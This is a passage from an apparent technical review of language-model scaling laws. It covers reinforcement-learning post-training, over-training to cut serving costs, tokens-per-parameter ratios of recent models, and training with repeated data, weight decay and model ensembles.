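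They then looked for the same effect in language models. Using the open OLMo training pipeline, they trained models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens. They inserted two invented tasks into ordinary text: comparing items in a hidden order, and modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). Both tasks used 100 randomly chosen tokens as the items, so they were unlikely to appear elsewhere in the training data. The frequency of the inserted examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

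The larger models learned much rarer versions of the tasks than the smaller ones did. They answered correctly on examples kept out of training, so they had learned the rules and not just memorized the answers. Models learned the comparison task less well from 100 examples every 100 batches than from one example in every batch, although the total was the same.

Huang and colleagues looked for interference directly by examining the neurons most involved in the comparison task. They measured how closely the gradient from ordinary text lined up with the direction that would improve the task, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same direction. For the 20-million-parameter model, the alignment averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch, so unrelated text kept changing those neurons. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the average was almost exactly zero.

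If this account is right, both small and large models can learn common patterns, and a larger model mainly learns them faster. On rare patterns, a small model would level off, and more data from the same mixture would not close the gap. The evidence for leveling off under much longer training comes from the regression experiment, because Huang et al. did not test language models trained far beyond the usual length. They suggest that making an important task more frequent in the training data might be cheaper than building a larger model.

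Chinchilla's formula, with the corrected constants, gives a rough estimate of how far more data could make up for a smaller model. A model with about 11 billion to 70 billion parameters could match Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 if it trained on enough additional tokens, but a model with fewer than 11 billion could not match it with any amount of data. The interference account would also help explain the interaction between size and data, because a model that retains more from each rare example gains more from seeing another one.

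### Reinforcement learning

The results so far concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers often train a model further with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) studied this for mathematics with Qwen2.5 models in seven sizes, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The model wrote several answers to each problem. Correct answers earned a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and training favored the answers that scored above the average for that problem.

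Tan and colleagues measured the share of 500 held-out problems that a model got wrong. They called this the test loss, but it is an error rate and can't be compared with a loss in nats. Larger models reached a given error rate after fewer training problems, and the error rate followed

log L = −k(N) × log D + E(N), with k(N) = Kmax/(1 + N0/N)

where D is the number of problems processed, k(N) is how fast a model of size N improves, and E(N) sets its starting level. Because k rises with N, larger models here are more sample-efficient in the second sense too. But k can never exceed Kmax, and the gains shrink noticeably beyond 32 billion parameters. In one of the fits for the base models, Kmax is 0.135 and N0 is 11.5 billion. Doubling the number of problems then cuts the error rate by 3.5 percent of its value for a 7-billion-parameter model, 6.7 percent for 32 billion and 7.8 percent for 72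 billion. The limit, for an infinitely large model, is 8.9 percent.

A formula fitted to the models with up to 32 billion parameters predicted the progress of the 72-billion model well, and Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters followed the same pattern with different constants. But part of the larger models' advantage may come from being better at the problems before training starts. If all of a model's answers to a problem are wrong, none scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. A weak model therefore learns from fewer of the problems it attempts. Even after training, the 0.5-billion model got more than 90 percent of the held-out problems wrong.

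The total number of problems processed mattered more than the number of distinct problems. With the total fixed, using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but using each 100 times led to overfitting. As in pretraining, the most sample-efficient model was not always the most compute-efficient. At equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one early in training because each step took less compute, so it could take more steps.

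## Choosing a model size when use is heavy or data is scarce

The 2020 and 2022 advice is meant to give the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. It excludes the compute used to run the model afterward and relies on an unlimited supply of fresh text. A developer who expects heavy use is better off training a smaller model for longer than the compute-optimal split suggests. One who is short of text but not compute often does better with a larger model, as long as it doesn't overfit.

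### The cost of missing the best size

A model can be moderately larger or smaller than the compute-optimal size without needing much more compute to reach the target loss. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, the extra compute stays below 20 percent for models between 0.53 and 2.25 times the optimal size, close to Kaplan et al.'s range of 0.6 to 2.2. Outside this range, the extra compute rises faster for models that are too small than for models that are too large. A model below about 15 percent of the optimal size cannot reach the target loss.

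Kaplan and colleagues saw uses for models both larger and smaller than the compute-optimal size. A model 2.2 times that size needs 45 percent fewer training steps, so it can finish training sooner if there is enough hardware to work in parallel. A smaller model takes less compute to run.

### Heavy use

Running a model takes about 2N operations per token, a third of what training takes. To reach a loss of 2.3, the 1-billion-parameter model compared earlier needed 343 billion training tokens, and the 10-billion-parameter model needed 26 billion. Training the smaller model takes about 4.9×10^20 more operations, but running it takes 1.8×10^10 fewer per token, so it uses less compute overall after serving about 27 billion tokens.

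The 10-billion model is easy to improve on because it is too large to be compute-optimal. The model that reaches that loss with the least training compute has about 2.9 billion parameters and needs 62 billion training tokens. The 1-billion model uses less total compute than this model only after serving about 270 billion tokens. The table gives the total compute for training and use, in units of 10^21 operations.

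| Tokens served | 1 billion parameters | 2.9 billion parameters | 10 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 27 billion | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 270 billion | 2.6 | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| 1 trillion | 4.1 | 6.8 | 21.6 |

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, developed a general method for this choice. For a fixed loss, they searched for the model size and number of training tokens that minimize the combined compute for training and serving. If a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens, training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer would cut total compute by 17 percent. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens served, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text as the larger model, which saves 28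 percent. If the model will serve far fewer tokens than it trains on, the Chinchilla split is still close to the best.

These figures use Hoffmann et al.'s original constants, and the corrected constants would change the exact sizes. The method also requires the developer to forecast demand before training.

### How well over-training works

Over-training means training a model on more tokens than is compute-optimal for its size. Hoffmann and colleagues mostly tested ratios below about 100 tokens per parameter, so it was unclear whether their formula would hold at much higher ratios.

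Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They rewrote Chinchilla's formula in terms of compute C and the ratio M = D/N, assuming that α and β are equal:

L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^−η) × C^−η

Here η is half of α, and a and b are fitted constants. The part in brackets depends only on M, so over-training multiplies the loss above E by a fixed factor. Extra compute still shrinks that excess at the same rate.

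This formula was fitted to five small runs, one of them at 320 tokens per parameter. It predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens to within 0.7 percent, although that run took 300 times as much compute as the five small ones together. Average scores across 17 benchmarks were also fairly predictable, but scores on single benchmarks often were not.

Sardana and colleagues went further, training a 150-million-parameter model on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and its loss was still falling at the end. But when they fitted Chinchilla's formula only to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated how much more text would help. Even when fitted to all their runs, the formula did not match the longest runs of the smallest model well. The interaction between size and data would have this effect, so the break-even points above are probably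 somewhat too favorable to the 1-billion-parameter model.

### What developers do

Developers now train many models on far more than the Chinchilla rule's 20 tokens per parameter. According to Gadre and colleagues, Llama 2 7B (2023) was trained on 290 tokens per parameter and Llama 3 8B (2024) on roughly 1,900. Larger models in the same family usually have lower ratios. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) gives 15.6 trillion training tokens for Llama 3, or about 39 per parameter for the 405-billion-parameter version.

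The ratio is harder to interpret for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. Compute per token depends on the active parameters, which are the ones the token uses, but the memory needed depends on all the parameters. The table therefore gives the ratio for both active and total parameters.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
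|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 12 billion | 12 trillion | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Trinity Nano | 6 billion | 1 billion | 10 trillion | 1,700 | 10,000 |
| Trinity Mini | 26 billion | 3 billion | 10 trillion | 385 | 3,300 |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 43 | 1,300 |
| Solar Open | 103 billion | 12 billion | 20 trillion (planned) | 195 | 1,700 |

The Trinity figures come from the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), and the Solar Open figures come from the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026). Trinity Large looks only mildly over-trained when we count all its parameters, but heavily over-trained when we count only the active ones. Neither ratio is directly comparable with Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, which Hoffmann et al. measured on models that use all their parameters for every token.

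Gemma 3 12B does use all its parameters for each token, but its training tokens include images, and it learned by imitating a larger model's predictions, according to *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026). It may therefore have learned more from each token than it would have in ordinary training.

These ratios also depend on hardware and deadlines, not just demand. The Solar Open team had 480 GPUs and wanted to train on 20 trillion tokens within three months, which they calculated would limit the model to about 10 billion active parameters.

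### Many attempts at each question

Developers also increasingly use extra compute on each question, by having a model reason at length or try several times. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, included this compute when calculating the best model size. A model with N parameters that makes k attempts uses about 2Nk operations per token, so with a fixed amount of compute, a model half the size can make twice as many attempts. When each model was allowed as much compute per token as the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla uses in a single attempt, the best choice was a much smaller model, trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

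The formulas were fitted to 106 models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, on simple tasks, and extrapolated from there. They also count a question as solved if any attempt is right, which is useful only if someone can tell which attempt that is. *Kinetics* (2025) reaches a different conclusion for long reasoning, where a large part of the computing resources goes to rereading the text generated so far, not to processing the parameters. In tests of Qwen3 models on competition mathematics, up to about 14 billion parameters, extra compute was better used on a larger model than on more attempts.

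Parameter count is an imperfect guide to running costs, even when models don't produce long reasoning. *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B generates text faster than Qwen3-0.6B, which has a different design and less than half as many parameters.

### Scarce data

When text is scarce, a developer can use extra compute to train a larger model or to train for more epochs on the same text. Either can lead to overfitting, and researchers have disagreed about which to prefer.

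Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to about 9 billion parameters on limited amounts of web text. For up to four epochs, repeated text was almost as good as fresh text. After that its value fell quickly, and by about 40 epochs further repetition was worth almost nothing. They described this by replacing the number of tokens processed with a smaller, effective number:

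D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs after the first, and R* is a fitted constant. D′ never exceeds U × (1 + R*), however often the text repeats.

Muennighoff and colleagues discounted in the same way any parameters beyond the compute-optimal number for the unique tokens. In their fit, extra parameters lost value sooner than extra epochs, so they advised increasing both, but epochs faster. In a test with 25 billion unique tokens, a model sized by Chinchilla's formula reached a loss of 2.376. A model with 27 percent fewer parameters reached a slightly lower loss, 2.359, with the same compute.

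Under this formula, more repetition can become useless but never harmful. In practice the loss does eventually rise, and Muennighoff and colleagues removed most of the runs where it did before fitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, kept such runs and added a penalty for overfitting to Chinchilla's formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ

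The first three terms count repeated text as new. The last term is the penalty for repetition, which is zero for a single epoch. For a model with 250 million parameters trained for 8 epochs on 200 million unique tokens, the penalty is about 0.135 nats.

The fitted exponents are δ = 1.68 for repeats and κ = 1.35 for model size, so doubling the number of repeats multiplies the penalty by 3.2, while doubling the model's size multiplies it by 2.5. With fixed compute and text, a model twice as large trains for half as many epochs. Doubling the size and going from 10 epochs to 5 (9 repeats to 4) therefore cuts the penalty by about a third. Past a certain compute budget, the best plan is to use a larger model and repeat the text less.

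Lovelace and colleagues tested this by training the model that each formula predicted to be best given 500 million unique tokens and 2×10^19 operations. They reported perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as fresh text | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff et al.'s form | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
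| Lovelace et al.'s form | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The first and last rows differ by about 0.14 nats. With half the compute, Chinchilla's formula gave a 390-million-parameter model trained for 8 epochs, which had a perplexity of 18.95. Doubling the compute and following the same formula therefore made the result worse.

### Why the advice differs

Lovelace et al. traced the opposite advice to the constants that Muennighoff et al. started from. Muennighoff et al. had taken the constants for the basic Chinchilla terms from Hoffmann et al.'s published results instead of fitting them to their own runs. Both groups used the same dataset, but their tokenizers and training code were different. The borrowed constants explained 71 percent of the variation in loss among Muennighoff et al.'s single-epoch runs, in which no data was repeated. Refitted constants explained 99 percent.

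Refitting the constants nearly eliminated the discount on extra parameters, whose constant (the equivalent of R* for parameters) rose from 5.3 to about 3,300. The discount had mainly compensated for errors in the basic terms. Without it, Muennighoff et al.'s own formula and data favor larger models and fewer epochs.

This explains why the formulas disagreed, but not why the smaller model did better in the direct comparison at 25 billion unique tokens. Lovelace et al. compared models on at most 500 million unique tokens and trained them all with the same learning rate. The case for larger models is therefore strongest for small datasets.

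### Preventing overfitting

The largest useful model size also depends on regularization, the methods that discourage overfitting. The most common is weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly toward zero at every step. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied weight decay with 200 million unique tokens and no limit on compute.

With weight decay at the usual 0.1, Kim and colleagues found that a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one, even after they tuned the number of epochs and the learning rate for each size. When they also tuned weight decay, the best value for the two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual setting. The loss then fell steadily as model size increased, following a curve that levels off at 3.43. Muennighoff et al. had expected that, with better regularization, performance would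 only level off as models grew, rather than get worse.

Increasing model size alone soon stops producing large gains. The fitted curve puts the 1.4-billion-parameter model within about 0.04 nats of the loss for an infinitely large model.

Lovelace et al. also found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut their overfitting penalty for repeated text by about 70 percent, though it raised the loss in single-epoch training. Xu and colleagues used strong weight decay and also trained their models to predict the next token from text in which random tokens were hidden. This addition lowered the loss by 0.006 nats for a 72-million-parameter model and by about 0.03 nats for a 1.4-billion-parameter one. They estimate that it was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

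With unlimited compute, averaging the predictions of several models worked better than training one very large model. Kim and colleagues also trained several 300-million-parameter models on the same 200 million tokens, with different random starting points and data orders, and averaged their predictions. Three such models were enough to beat the 3.43 limit, and the estimated limit for infinitely many was 3.34. One possible reason is that each model picks up somewhat different patterns from the text.

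Using larger models, more of them, and settings tuned for the group lowered the estimated limit on loss to 3.17. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match that. The limits for both methods are extrapolations, but a group of five 1.4-billion-parameter models that was actually trained did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much data.

A group of models takes a lot of compute to run, which is a problem if use is heavy and data is also scarce. Kim and colleagues therefore had a group of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained a single model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original training text. The single model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the group and 3.57 for the best 300-million-parameter model trained in the ordinary way. It takes an eighth of the group's compute to run.
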